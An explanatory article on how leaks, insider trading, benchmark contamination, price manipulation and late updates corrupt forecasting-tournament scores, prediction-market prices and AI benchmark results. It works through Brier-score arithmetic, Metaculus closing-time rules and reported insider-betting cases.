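# Protecting AI forecasts and evaluation results from leaked information and late informed updates

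## What early information does to a forecast record or a test score

In forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, a forecast is a probability that someone puts on an event before it happens. Tournament forecasters compete for accuracy, and market participants bet money. In recent years, researchers have asked AI models to forecast the same events, while AI developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, to measure what their models can do. Readers can treat the resulting scores as measures of skill only if the forecaster or model did not already have the answers. This applies both to forecasts about AI, such as the release date of a model, and to forecasts that AI systems make about elections or inflation.

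### Questions and prices

A forecasting question must be worded precisely enough that strangers would agree afterwards on what happened. An invented example is "Will developer D release model M before 1 July?" On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, every question has a closing time, after which forecasts no longer count. An administrator then resolves the question by ruling Yes or No, or by ruling that the facts are too unclear or the question too flawed to score. Until the question closes, forecasters can revise their forecasts as often as they like, and Metaculus encourages them to do so when new information appears.

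In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, give the example of a token on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, which was bought for 8 cents and paid a dollar, a return of 1,150%. People commonly read the price as a probability, so that 62 cents means 62%. Le (2026) points out in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* that this reading is right only if events priced at 62 cents happen about 62% of the time.

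Prediction market prices often roughly match how often events happen, but Le's analysis of 353 million trades on two large markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, found persistent exceptions. Political prices are too close to 50%. For example, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before resolution corresponded to a probability of about 83%. Very low prices are harder to interpret. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when every market counted equally, which suggests that unlikely outcomes are overpriced. But the same purchases gained 4.1% when they first grouped related markets by event.

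*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) also questions, on theoretical grounds, what a price can reveal. It shows that if traders are indifferent to risk and differ in their beliefs, the price implies only that their average belief lies within an interval centred on that price. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) finds that the price is close to the average belief in a broad class of models. For leaks, the more important part of Manski's result is that the price doesn't reveal how widely beliefs are spread. A contract may trade at 70 cents because all the traders believe the probability is near 70%, or it may trade at that price even though one of them already knows the outcome.

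### The Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by turning the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which presents a benchmark for AI forecasters, gives an example in which an AI agent says 80%, the market price is 60 cents, and the event happens. The agent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the event had not happened, the agent would have scored 0.64 and the market 0.36. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

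The squaring makes the score reward honest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. If the question is whether a fair die will come up six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% expects about 0.72 under this rule, and one who says 5% expects about 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses S(P, Q) for the average penalty for reporting P when outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the minimum. The paper credits Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster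 could not "play".

The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Let q be the true probability, p the stated one, and X the outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-X)^2] = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only p, and p appears only in the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

The first term, (p − q)², is the penalty for poor judgement. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) calculates that missing the true probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the score on average. The second term, q(1 − q), is the penalty for not knowing the outcome. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.21 for a 70% event and 0.0475 for a 5% event. Better judgement can't reduce this penalty, but more information can, because q is closer to 0 or 1 for a better-informed person.

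Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that among forecasters who make the best use of their information, the one with more information expects a better score under any strictly proper rule, unless the extra information would leave the forecast unchanged. Organisers therefore cannot solve the problem of leaks by switching to another proper rule, because proper rules reward honest reporting, and a person who has a leaked answer and forecasts 99% is reporting honestly.

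### How the answer gets in

Outcome-relevant information is anything that would change a well-informed person's probability for the outcome. A leak occurs when some forecasters or models get such information before the rules assume anyone has it. Even without a leak, a late change of forecast can corrupt a result, so the question about model M can go wrong in three ways.

A forecaster may know the outcome early. An engineer at developer D sees the launch calendar in May and forecasts 99%, while everyone outside the company forecasts 60%. The engineer is an insider, someone who has non-public information relevant to the outcome through a job, a duty or a personal tie. An outsider might get close to 99% through legitimate work, such as noticing that D has begun testing M in public under another name. Economists call trading on either kind of information informed trading. A scoring rule scores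 both forecasts the same way because its only inputs are the forecast and the outcome.

Suppose a researcher asks a language model the question a year later and tells it to forecast as if it were still May. This is a backtest, which treats past events as if they were still to come. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call live questions, which have not yet resolved, the gold standard, but testing on them can take months or years, so researchers fall back on backtests. If the model's training data included coverage of the launch, or a search tool returns a later article, the model can give the answer without predicting anything. Researchers usually guard against this with the knowledge cutoff, the date when the developer says the training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are no guarantee.

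Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem, called contamination, when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or can be looked up during the test. A model that can solve 60% of the tasks scores 64% if it has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. A weaker model that can solve 30% scores 37% with the same tenth memorised. Contamination raises both scores, but it also narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 27 because the weaker model gains more.

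The remaining route involves no secret. D releases M on 10 June, but the question was due to close on 30 June, and an administrator doesn't resolve it until the 12th. For two days, anyone who reads the news can move to 99%. If the platform scores each person's last forecast, the leaderboard will partly reflect who happened to log in during those two days. Nobody has cheated, and 99% was the right forecast. The problem is that the scoring period continued after the outcome was known.

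Honest updating can look much the same in the data. Suppose that on 1 June D's chief executive says publicly that M is "weeks away", and a forecaster goes from 60% to 75%. Every competitor could hear the remark, and the outcome was still in doubt. A tournament is largely meant to measure how well forecasters judge news like this, and a rule that penalized all late changes would penalize that skill too. The engineer and the backtested model fail the first condition, that the information be open to everyone under the rules of the test. The people who updated on 11 June fail the second, that the outcome still be in doubt. The second condition is a matter of degree. If D announces on a Monday that the launch is on Tuesday, a little doubt remains.

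### Twenty questions and four leaks

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If such a forecaster gives 70% on 20 questions, the expected Brier score on each is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and so is the expected average. If the answers to four randomly chosen questions then leak, the forecaster gives 99% to the correct outcome on those four and scores 0.0001 on each. The expected average falls to (16 × 0.21 + 4 × 0.0001) / 20, or about 0.168.

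The forecaster has become no better at forecasting. To score 0.168 without leaks, a calibrated forecaster would have to know enough to say about 79% on every question. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote early results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasters, on which experienced human "superforecasters" scored 0.096 and members of the public about 0.121. The four leaks improved the forecaster's score by 0.042, which is more than the gap of about 0.025 between those two groups.

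Checking the forecaster's calibration would not expose this, because the 70% forecasts still come true 70% of the time and the 99% forecasts come true slightly more than 99% of the time. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a finer tool, a decomposition of the average Brier score that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use to analyse AI agents. It splits the score into the uncertainty of the questions, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination, meaning how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. In the example, the uncertainty stays at 0.21 and the penalty stays near zero, but the credit rises from zero to about 0.042, as it also would if the forecaster had real skill.

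A longer record does not help either. On 20 independent questions, luck alone typically moves the average by about 0.04 in either direction, so a gain of 0.042 from leaks would not stand out. With 200 questions and 40 leaks, the typical effect of luck falls to about 0.013, while the gain from leaks is still 0.042. Scores become a better measure of skill as forecasts accumulate, as Metaculus says, but only because luck affects them less. If leaks continue at the same rate, a longer record also makes the gain from them look more like skill.

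The effect of a leak depends heavily on which questions it covers. Knowing the answer lowers a forecaster's Brier score by almost 0.25 on a coin flip, but by less than 0.05 on an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who knows the outcome of every rare-event question but has no skill on the coin flips would still average 0.125. Organisers who can protect only some questions should probably start with those whose outcomes are most uncertain.

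Leaks also hurt the scores of forecasters who never saw them. Metaculus's Peer score compares each forecaster with all the others on the same question, and the scores on a question always sum to zero, so an insider's gain lowers the others' scores. Scoring forecasts against a market price has a similar weakness. Foresight Arena's Alpha Score is the Brier score of the market price minus that of the agent. If insiders have already pushed the price to 99 cents and the event happens, an agent that forecast 70% without the leaked information gets an Alpha Score of about -0.09.

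### Deciding now and measuring skill

People want forecasts so they can act on them and so they can find out, over many questions, who forecasts well. A company deciding whether to build its product on M or on a rival model, for example, wants the best probability available today. Metaculus says it aims both to help individuals, companies and governments make better decisions and to measure each forecaster's relative skill.

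The engineer's 99% is useful to the company because, if it moves the public forecast, the company learns about the launch weeks early. The argument for letting insiders trade rests on this benefit. It is supported by standard models of trading, in which large trades can carry private information and make prices more accurate. In Le's data, however, large trades in political contracts on Kalshi were associated with prices further from the true frequencies, though the same pattern on Polymarket did not hold up under stricter statistical checks. Large trades are not always informed, so this is weak evidence about people who do know the answer. It does suggest that a company watching the market should not assume that a big bet reflects leaked information.

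The engineer's forecast is misleading as a measure of skill, and that can harm later decisions. Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second, more elaborate aggregate that weighted users using their track records. Under such a system, an engineer with a superb record on D's launches gets extra weight on questions about elections or epidemics, where the engineer knows no more than anyone else.

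A contaminated benchmark lacks even the short-term benefit, because whoever wrote the test already had the answers and nobody learns anything when a model repeats them. A customer who chooses a model by its score may also get one that does worse on new tasks than a lower-scoring one.

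## Listing who can know or shape the outcome before the public

An organiser can't protect a question without knowing who might get the answer early. At developer D, the engineer learned the launch date from a calendar, but the people who write the announcement, run the safety tests or brief reporters would know it too. For each question, the organiser should first list everyone who will know the answer before the public, and when and how they will learn it. The list should also include everyone who can change the answer or the source used to settle the question.

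It is easy to leave people off both lists, and past cases help identify who is missing. The evidence for these cases varies a lot. US prosecutors have charged two of the people described below, and OpenAI has dismissed an employee. Most of the other cases rest on suspicious patterns in Polymarket's trading records. Its public ledger shows what each wallet (an account on the ledger) bought and when, but not who owns it.

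### People who plan the event

In late 2025, Polymarket offered contracts on whether US forces would be in Venezuela by 31 January 2026, and whether its president, Nicolás Maduro, would be out of power by then. Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier, had been involved in planning the operation to capture Maduro since about 8 December, according to *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market*, which the Justice Department published in April 2026. Prosecutors allege that he opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December and made about 13 bets totaling $33,034, all on Yes. US forces seized Maduro before dawn on 3 January, and President Trump announced it hours later. Van Dyke allegedly made $409,881.

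Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), which covers a later case. His lawyers say the bets were gambling and that commodities law doesn't cover them. Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026) reported that the judge appeared sceptical of this argument at a hearing on 7 October and that the trial was due to start on 7 December.

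A list for the Maduro questions could not have named the planners, because the operation was secret. It could still have included "anyone planning military action in Venezuela" and noted that such people might know weeks ahead. If the allegations are true, Van Dyke joined the planning almost four weeks before the public announcement.

Similar trades came before the US-Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir's study of informed trading on Polymarket, describes six newly created wallets that together made about $1.2 million on whether the US would strike by that date, buying shares for as little as 10 cents. One wallet's owner, trading as "Magamyman", placed a first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when prices implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000. Mitts and Ofir caution that they can't rule out coincidence without direct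 evidence of what a trader knew. Israeli authorities have separately indicted a military reservist and a civilian for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket, so a list for a military question should include civilians as well as military personnel.

Product launches are exposed in a similar way, because many employees have to know the date. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet in the previous week that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. This is weak evidence of a leak, because an attentive outsider may have good reasons to expect a launch a week ahead, and reporters are more likely to notice accounts that won than those that bet on other dates and lost.

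The bets on the launch of OpenAI's web browser in 2025 look more suspicious. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. These figures come from Unusual Whales, a financial data company, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. One person could have owned several of the wallets, and a rumour on social media could have brought in many newcomers at once. But because the newcomers bet so much on a launch date and all chose the right side, they probably included someone who had been told about the launch in advance.

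The same February 2026 Wired report revealed that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. This case is confirmed because an OpenAI executive announced the dismissal to staff. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the person owned any of the 13 wallets.

Unusual Whales also flagged a bet from November 2023. Two days after OpenAI removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 and never used the wallet to bet again. For that question, the people to list were board members, executives, major investors and their lawyers, and what they knew could have changed from hour to hour. A launch calendar would not have shown when they had inside information.

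### People who can look up the answer

In 2025, Polymarket offered contracts on who would be the most-searched person in Google's annual Year in Search ranking. In May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with fraud and money laundering over bets on the ranking. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he saw the data in an internal tool with a banner reading "Google Confidential". He allegedly risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the day Google published the ranking, and made about $1.2 million.

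The winner was the singer D4vd, whose price was near zero when Spagnuolo bet on him, according to the complaint as reported by ABC News. Spagnuolo also staked hundreds of thousands of dollars against better-known people such as Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump, even when Polymarket prices made them likely winners, according to Fortune (2026). Anyone who knows the winner also knows that everyone else lost, so a single leaked name can reveal the outcome of the contract on every candidate. If the figures are right, he made about 44 cents per dollar risked, far less than Van Dyke's alleged twelve dollars. Organisers who look only for winning long shots would miss many of these bets.

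Courthouse News' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* says Spagnuolo allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched after internal data showed D4vd in the lead. If so, the tool at first gave him only better evidence than outsiders had, and its data later came close to giving him the answer. An organiser should therefore record the date when each listed person's information becomes useful and the date when it becomes nearly conclusive.

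Google said the tool was available to all its employees. An organiser who had listed only the team that compiles Year in Search could easily have missed a security engineer. Many companies probably have similar tools for AI results, such as dashboards of benchmark scores that people outside the research team can open.

The charges against Spagnuolo are still allegations. In September 2026 his lawyers asked the court to dismiss them, arguing mainly that US law does not cover the bets. According to the Wired account in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), he did not outright deny that he had made money from internal information.

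### People who hear it from someone else

Secrets also spread through families and friends. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, Kalshi offered contracts on which celebrities would attend. The Wall Street Journal's *Is This Insider Information?* (2026) describes how a tip about Amazon founder Jeff Bezos reached a University of Miami fraternity whose members included his stepson. Members began to bet that Bezos would not attend, and the price of a contract on his attendance fell from about 70 cents to 30, according to Blockport's *College Super Bowl rumors trigger Kalshi insider reviews*, a short summary and a weaker source than the Journal. Blockport adds that a false tip about the actor Mark Wahlberg drove more than $24 million in trading. Someone who hears a tip often can't tell whether it came from an insider, and anyone who wants to move a price can invent one.

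Popular Information's *Bad Bunny’s dancers, Kalshi, and the insider trading problem* points out that the halftime show's dancers, musicians and crew all knew which song the singer Bad Bunny would play first, as did anyone who happened to be near the rehearsals. Some bettors listened from outside the stadium, according to Michigan Public (2026). Listening from outside is closer to research than to inside knowledge, because anyone could have stood there, but an organiser should still list it as a way to learn the outcome early.

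One Polymarket account was right on 17 of 18 bets about the halftime show, which could happen without a leak. If each bet had a 70% chance of winning and the bets were independent, a bettor with no inside knowledge would get at least 17 right about once in 70 attempts. Several of the many people betting on the show could have done this by luck. The record would be stronger evidence of a leak if most of the winning bets had been long shots.

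Inside knowledge can come from someone's personal life rather than from an employer or an official secret. Mitts and Ofir describe a Polymarket user called "romanticpaul" who bought heavily into contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. For the launch of model M, a list that covers only D's employees leaves out their partners, housemates and former colleagues. The organiser can't name these people, but can assume that the launch date is more likely to reach someone outside D when more employees know it and when they know it for longer.

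### People who can change the answer

Bad Bunny could choose the first song as well as know it in advance. People wagered more than $100 million on that choice, according to Popular Information. A performer could buy $1,000 of contracts on a song trading at 5 cents, play it, and collect $20,000. People who control an outcome can profit more than people who only know it, because they can pick whichever answer pays best instead of accepting the price of a fixed one.

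AI launch dates are easy to control in this way. If D plans to release M on 30 June and the question asks about a launch before 1 July, a manager who has bet on No only needs to delay the release by one day. Software launches often slip for ordinary reasons, so colleagues might never suspect the bet. Asking about a whole quarter makes such a delay harder to hide, although a one-day delay can still change the outcome if the launch is planned for the quarter's last day.

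Questions decided by a few people deserve more attention than questions decided by millions of voters. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* analyzed all the platform's settled markets and found disproportionately strong signs of insider trading in political markets whose outcomes a group of insiders decides, especially those about military action. Those insiders can usually both know the outcome and affect it, and the trading pattern alone isn't enough to tell knowledge from influence.

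The list needs a separate entry for the source that settles the question. Year in Search contracts depended on a ranking that Google compiles, so employees who could edit the ranking could have changed the outcome without changing what anyone searched for. The charges against Spagnuolo concern reading the data, not editing it. Similarly, someone who can edit a web page might briefly post a false statement there just as the organiser checks it. An organiser can reduce this risk by naming a second source in advance and allowing time for corrections before resolving the question.

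The people who resolve the question also belong on the list. After the Super Bowl, prediction markets had to decide whether the rapper Cardi B's appearance in the halftime show counted as a performance. Cohen (2026) reported that at least one trader complained to the US derivatives regulator about Kalshi's handling of the question, and that some Polymarket users objected to the result there. The show was already public, but someone who knew how a platform would rule would still have had valuable private information.

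### Pushing the price

A trader can distort a forecast without knowing or changing the outcome, by buying enough shares to move the price. Politicians have done this to look more likely to win, and an AI company could have a similar motive in a market on which company has the best model. Many economists expected other traders to undo such a push quickly. In a 1998 study, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

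Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the largest field experiment on the question and found much slower recovery. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups on Manifold, whose users at the time traded in a play currency that they could turn into donations to charity. They bought enough Yes shares to raise the price by five percentage points in the first group, enough No shares to lower it by five points in the second, and left the third alone.

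The trades opened a 10-point gap between the average prices in the Yes and No groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The random assignment is good evidence that the trades caused the remaining gap.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the slow recovery with a model in which traders learn from prices. If a push raises the price above a trader's estimate, the trader buys No shares, which brings the price back down. But a trader who treats the higher price as evidence raises their own estimate, so they have less reason to bet against the price. In the simulations, the price does not recover at all if traders fully adopt it as their own estimate.

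Markets recovered faster when traders had other evidence. When the same question appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 23% for other markets. Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered by 33%, and those with fewer by 17%. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, because Rasooly and Rozzi could not randomly assign the number of traders or whether a question appeared on Metaculus, and the differences were only weakly significant.

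The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders when the experimenters placed their bets. The experimenters also skipped any market where the push would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, worth $2. A later experiment used 110 markets with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The push was four points and cost about $16 on average, and prices again recovered only partly over the following days. These results are more relevant to the many AI questions that attract a few dozen traders, some of which were in the sample. They don't show that someone could cheaply hold a false price on a Polymarket contract with millions of dollars at stake.

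A small push to the market price barely changes its score but can affect a decision more. If the price was right before the push, moving it by five points adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score. Moving it by 20 points adds 0.04, about as much as the four leaked answers were worth in the earlier example. Someone whose AI agent is judged by how far it beats the market, as in Foresight Arena's Alpha Score, could gain that much by pushing the price just before the organiser records it. Averaging the price over several days would make this more expensive than if the organiser used a single reading.

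### Trading with oneself

Wash trading means buying and selling without taking a real position, usually between accounts that have the same owner or cooperating owners. It makes a market look busier than it is. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it on Polymarket with a method that assumes wash traders form groups whose members trade mostly with one another.

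Researchers attributed about 25% of all Polymarket volume to wash trading, with a peak of nearly 60% in December 2024, in results that first appeared in November 2025. They flagged about 1.26 million wallets, or nearly 15% of those on the platform, Gizmodo reported. The researchers stress that these are estimates and not definitive, according to Fortune (2025). Lawful trading programs that continually buy and sell can leave a pattern similar to wash trading.

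Wash trades can leave the price unchanged, so the forecast may still be sound. But organisers often treat heavy trading as a sign that a price is reliable, and Rasooly and Rozzi's results partly support this when the trading is real. Fake volume doesn't bring in traders who would correct a bad price. Counting wallets instead of dollars is not much safer, since one person can open many wallets. A better check is the current cost of moving the price by five points.

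### A list for a leaderboard question

Suppose an organiser asks on 1 May, "Which company will lead leaderboard L at noon on 30 June?" Visitors to L compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and L ranks the models by these votes. Developer D will release model M on 10 June. In May the organiser doesn't know the release date and would at first write "weeks before release" in the third column. The table shows the list with the dates filled in.

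| Who | What they may know | From about when | How they learn it | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's launch staff | M's release date | Early May | Launch calendar, internal messages | Move the release to before or after 30 June |
| D's testing staff | How M compares with the current leader | Mid-May | Internal tests, private votes on L | Choose which version of M to enter |
| Rival developers | Their own releases that could overtake M | Weeks before each release | Their own calendars and tests | Bring a release forward or hold it back |
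| Outside evaluators | M's abilities, perhaps its release date | Mid-May | Early access under a confidentiality agreement | Delay the release by reporting a serious fault |
| Leaderboard staff | Votes on unreleased models, the date of the next update | Late May | L's database | Add a model, discard votes, alter the ranking formula |
| Early testers | M's quality and rough release date | Late May | Preview access for customers and partners | Recognise M's style and vote for it |
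| Press | M's exact release time, D's own test results | 8 June | Briefings under embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set time | Publish early |
| Question writer and resolver | How they will treat a tie or a missing update | 1 May | Drafts and private messages | The ruling |

Each row should also cover people who have access but no formal role, as the Google case suggests. The row for D's testing staff should therefore include everyone who can open the results, as well as those who produce them. The organiser should note that outsiders may recognise M while it is unnamed on L, so that no one later mistakes their forecasts for evidence of a leak.

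A rough calculation can show which rows matter most. Suppose outsiders think M has a 60% chance of coming out in time and an 80% chance of taking first place if it does, and that D can't lead without it. D's chance of leading is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and an outsider who forecasts 48% has an expected Brier score of about 0.25 (lower is better). The expected score is 0.096 for someone at D who knows only whether M will be out in time, and 0.192 for an evaluator who knows only whether M is good enough to lead. With these numbers, knowing the launch calendar improves a forecast more than knowing the test results, but if everyone already expected M in June, the test results would help more.

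The ranking of the rows also changes over time. Once D releases M on 10 June, nobody can learn anything new about M from D's calendar, and the main secrets are the rivals' plans and the votes that L has not yet published. By the evening of 29 June, the leaderboard staff may be almost certain of the answer, and they can still change it, for example by adding a rival's new model that night instead of two days later.

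## Choosing the closing time, and when it may be moved back

A list of who may learn the answer, and when, helps an organiser decide when to stop counting forecasts. If leaderboard staff may be almost certain of the answer by the evening of 29 June, a question about noon on 30 June could close on 28 June. If a question closes too late, people get credit for reading the news. Metaculus warned in an early draft of its closing policy that closing too early frustrates forecasters, who can no longer predict, and loses useful information.

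The leaderboard question has a fixed date, but outsiders don't know in advance when developer D will release model M. Organisers are therefore tempted to wait for the release and then move the closing time back to before it. This is called retroactive closure, and on many questions it lets forecasters improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

### Four kinds of question

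In the draft, Metaculus sorted questions into four kinds. The table compares its advice with Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which apply now.

| Kind of question | Example | Closing time in the early draft | Closing time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome settled at a known time | A match, a scheduled data release | Just before that time | Same |
| Unknown time that doesn't affect the outcome | Whether a rocket launch succeeds | Moved back to before the launch | Same |
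| Event that may or may not happen by a deadline | Whether D releases M by 30 June | Half to two-thirds of the way to the deadline | Shortly before the deadline |
| Total that builds up steadily | Cases of an illness by a given date | Usually two-thirds of the way or later | No separate rule |

When the outcome has a known time, the organiser can close the question before any insider learns the answer. Suppose a statistics office finishes an inflation figure on Monday and publishes it on Thursday. Closing on Sunday night loses a few days of forecasts but removes the advantage of everyone who sees the figure early. The question closes on Sunday whatever the figure is, so the early close gives nobody a reason to submit a forecast that differs from what they believe.

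A question on whether a rocket launch will succeed can close just before the launch, even if the launch slips from March to August. If the chance of success is the same in both months, the organiser learns nothing about the outcome from the date. The organiser has to announce this closing rule from the start.

The advice on deadline questions changed because the scoring changed. In October 2016, Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced scores averaged over time, which reward people for being right early and give last-minute forecasts very little effect. Metaculus was also considering basing part of the score on the final forecast. Under the draft system, points built up steadily while a question was open, and forecasters got an extra 50% when it closed. That bonus probably explains why Metaculus wanted deadline questions to close early, since a late close would have given it to people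 who could already see the likely outcome. Metaculus has since replaced that scoring system and now says the old advice is no longer needed.

The current guidelines have no category for a total that builds up steadily, but the organiser must still choose when to close the question. Suppose the question is how many security incidents D will report in June, and incidents arrive at random at an average rate of 10 a month. A good forecast made on 1 June is typically off by about 3.2 incidents. With five days left, the typical error falls to about 1.3, because most of the count is already public. An organiser who wants to measure foresight could close the question in mid-June, as long as the date is fixed in advance.

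A similar question, "Will D report at least 15 incidents in June?", needs different treatment. It can resolve Yes as soon as the fifteenth incident occurs but can resolve No only at the end of the month, so it behaves like a deadline question. The draft allowed such questions to close retroactively some time before the count reached the threshold, but the later rule does not.

The draft was generally more permissive. It treated retroactive closure as more acceptable the more independent the outcome was of the timing, and moderators generally had to follow whatever a question specified. Metaculus's later FAQ allows retroactive closure only when the timing is unknown and the outcome is independent of it. Metaculus ignores any improper retroactive clause when it resolves a question.

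### Ending the score at the event

Deadline questions are usually scored with truncation, which ends the scored period when the event happens if that is before the scheduled closing time. Suppose the question about M opens on 1 June and is due to close at the end of 30 June, and D releases M at the end of 10 June. If higher scores are better, a forecaster who earned 60 points a day until the release gets zero for each of the remaining 20 days, and so averages 20 points a day over the full 30 days.

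People who were right find this annoying. The Metaculus Scores FAQ has an entry titled "Why did I get a small score when I was right?", which explains that each day works like a separate question, and that the weight of each day must be the same or at least decided in advance. Truncation also means that forecasters gain nothing by moving to 99% on 11 June after reading about the release, because days after the event aren't scored, even if an administrator doesn't resolve the question until the 12th.

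A short calculation shows why the weights matter. Let q be the forecaster's true probability of Yes on some day and p the probability they report. Let w_Y be the average weight that the day's forecast will get if the answer is Yes, and w_N the average weight if it is No. The expected weighted Brier score, where lower is better, is

$$q\,w_Y(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,w_N\,p^2$$

and the report that minimises it is

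$$p^* = \frac{q\,w_Y}{q\,w_Y + (1-q)\,w_N}$$

If the two weights are equal, they cancel, and the best report is q. The best report is below q if a forecast tends to count for less when the answer is Yes, and above q if it tends to count for more. Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the best report is the same under all of them.

Truncation passes this test. On 5 June everyone can see that M isn't out, and that day's forecast will get one-thirtieth of the total weight whether D releases M on the 10th or never releases it. The rocket question passes too, because the launch date may affect how much a forecast counts but is unrelated to whether the launch succeeds.

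Organisers who use the Brier score need to be careful with the zeros, because zero is a perfect score. If forecasters answered different questions, those who happened to pick questions that resolved early would look better than they are. Scoring each forecaster relative to the crowd on the same days avoids this, because a zero then means the forecaster did as well as the crowd.

The same choice comes up when researchers grade market prices. *election eve methodology*, a note on how studies measure the accuracy of prediction markets, finds that the classic studies used prices up to the event, while more recent ones have moved towards using prices from the time of formal resolution. Its example is a 2025 study by Clinton and Huang, which used the final closing price before each market resolved. If trading continues after the votes are counted, the last price partly measures whether traders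 read the news.

A late close can be harmless to traders. In Manifold Markets' fixed-payout markets, each trader's profit if correct is set when they bet, and later bettors reacting to news can't reduce it, so Manifold lets people bet for as long as possible. Its free-response markets used a different system in which early bettors could lose out to better-informed late ones, so Manifold told the creators of those markets to close them before the answer was clear.

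Organisers should store the scheduled closing time separately from the time when scoring actually ended, because an AI forecaster given the questions later could infer answers from the actual time. If a question asks whether something will happen by 30 June and is listed as closed on 10 June, it almost certainly resolved Yes. The scheduled date can also be a clue. The organisers of *The Autocast Competition*, a contest for AI forecasters, acknowledged that the time left until the closing date helps on some true-or-false questions, though they said it was not decisive for most.

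### Moving the close to before the event

Metaculus says forecasters often like retroactive closure because it keeps their points from being truncated. It also seems to solve the problem of late informed updates. If rumours usually start about a week before a launch, scoring could ignore everyone's forecasts from the last seven days.

Suppose M has a 1% chance of coming out each day, given that it isn't out yet, and 30 days remain. The true probability of a release by the deadline is

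$$1 - 0.99^{30} = 26.0\%$$

Now suppose the organiser will move the closing time back seven days from the release, if there is one. Today's forecast will then count only if M does not come out in the next seven days. There are two ways for it to count:

- M comes out between day 8 and day 30, which has a probability of 0.99⁷ − 0.99³⁰, or 19.2%.
- M doesn't come out by the deadline, which has a probability of 0.99³⁰, or 74.0%.

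The best report is the share of Yes outcomes among the cases that count:

$$\frac{0.99^{7} - 0.99^{30}}{0.99^{7}} = 1 - 0.99^{23} = 20.6\%$$

An honest forecaster who says 26.0% therefore expects a worse score than one who says 20.6%. In effect, the organiser has changed the question to "If M isn't out in the next seven days, will it be out by the deadline?" 20.6% is the honest answer to that question, but anyone reading the published forecast will think it answers the original one.

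The distortion gets worse near the deadline. With seven days left, the true probability is 6.8%, but today's forecast can count only if M is not released, so the best report is 0%. The distortion is also larger for more likely events. If the daily chance of release is 5% and 30 days are left, the true probability is 78.5% but the best report is 69.3%.

Even if everyone reports honestly, the rule will tend to move forecasters who are habitually too pessimistic about releases up the leaderboard. A calibration check will also mislead the organiser, because among the forecasts that count, those giving a 26.0% probability will come true only 20.6% of the time.

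In the early draft, Metaculus already advised against retroactive closure for events that occur at a roughly constant rate, because their probability falls steadily as the deadline approaches.

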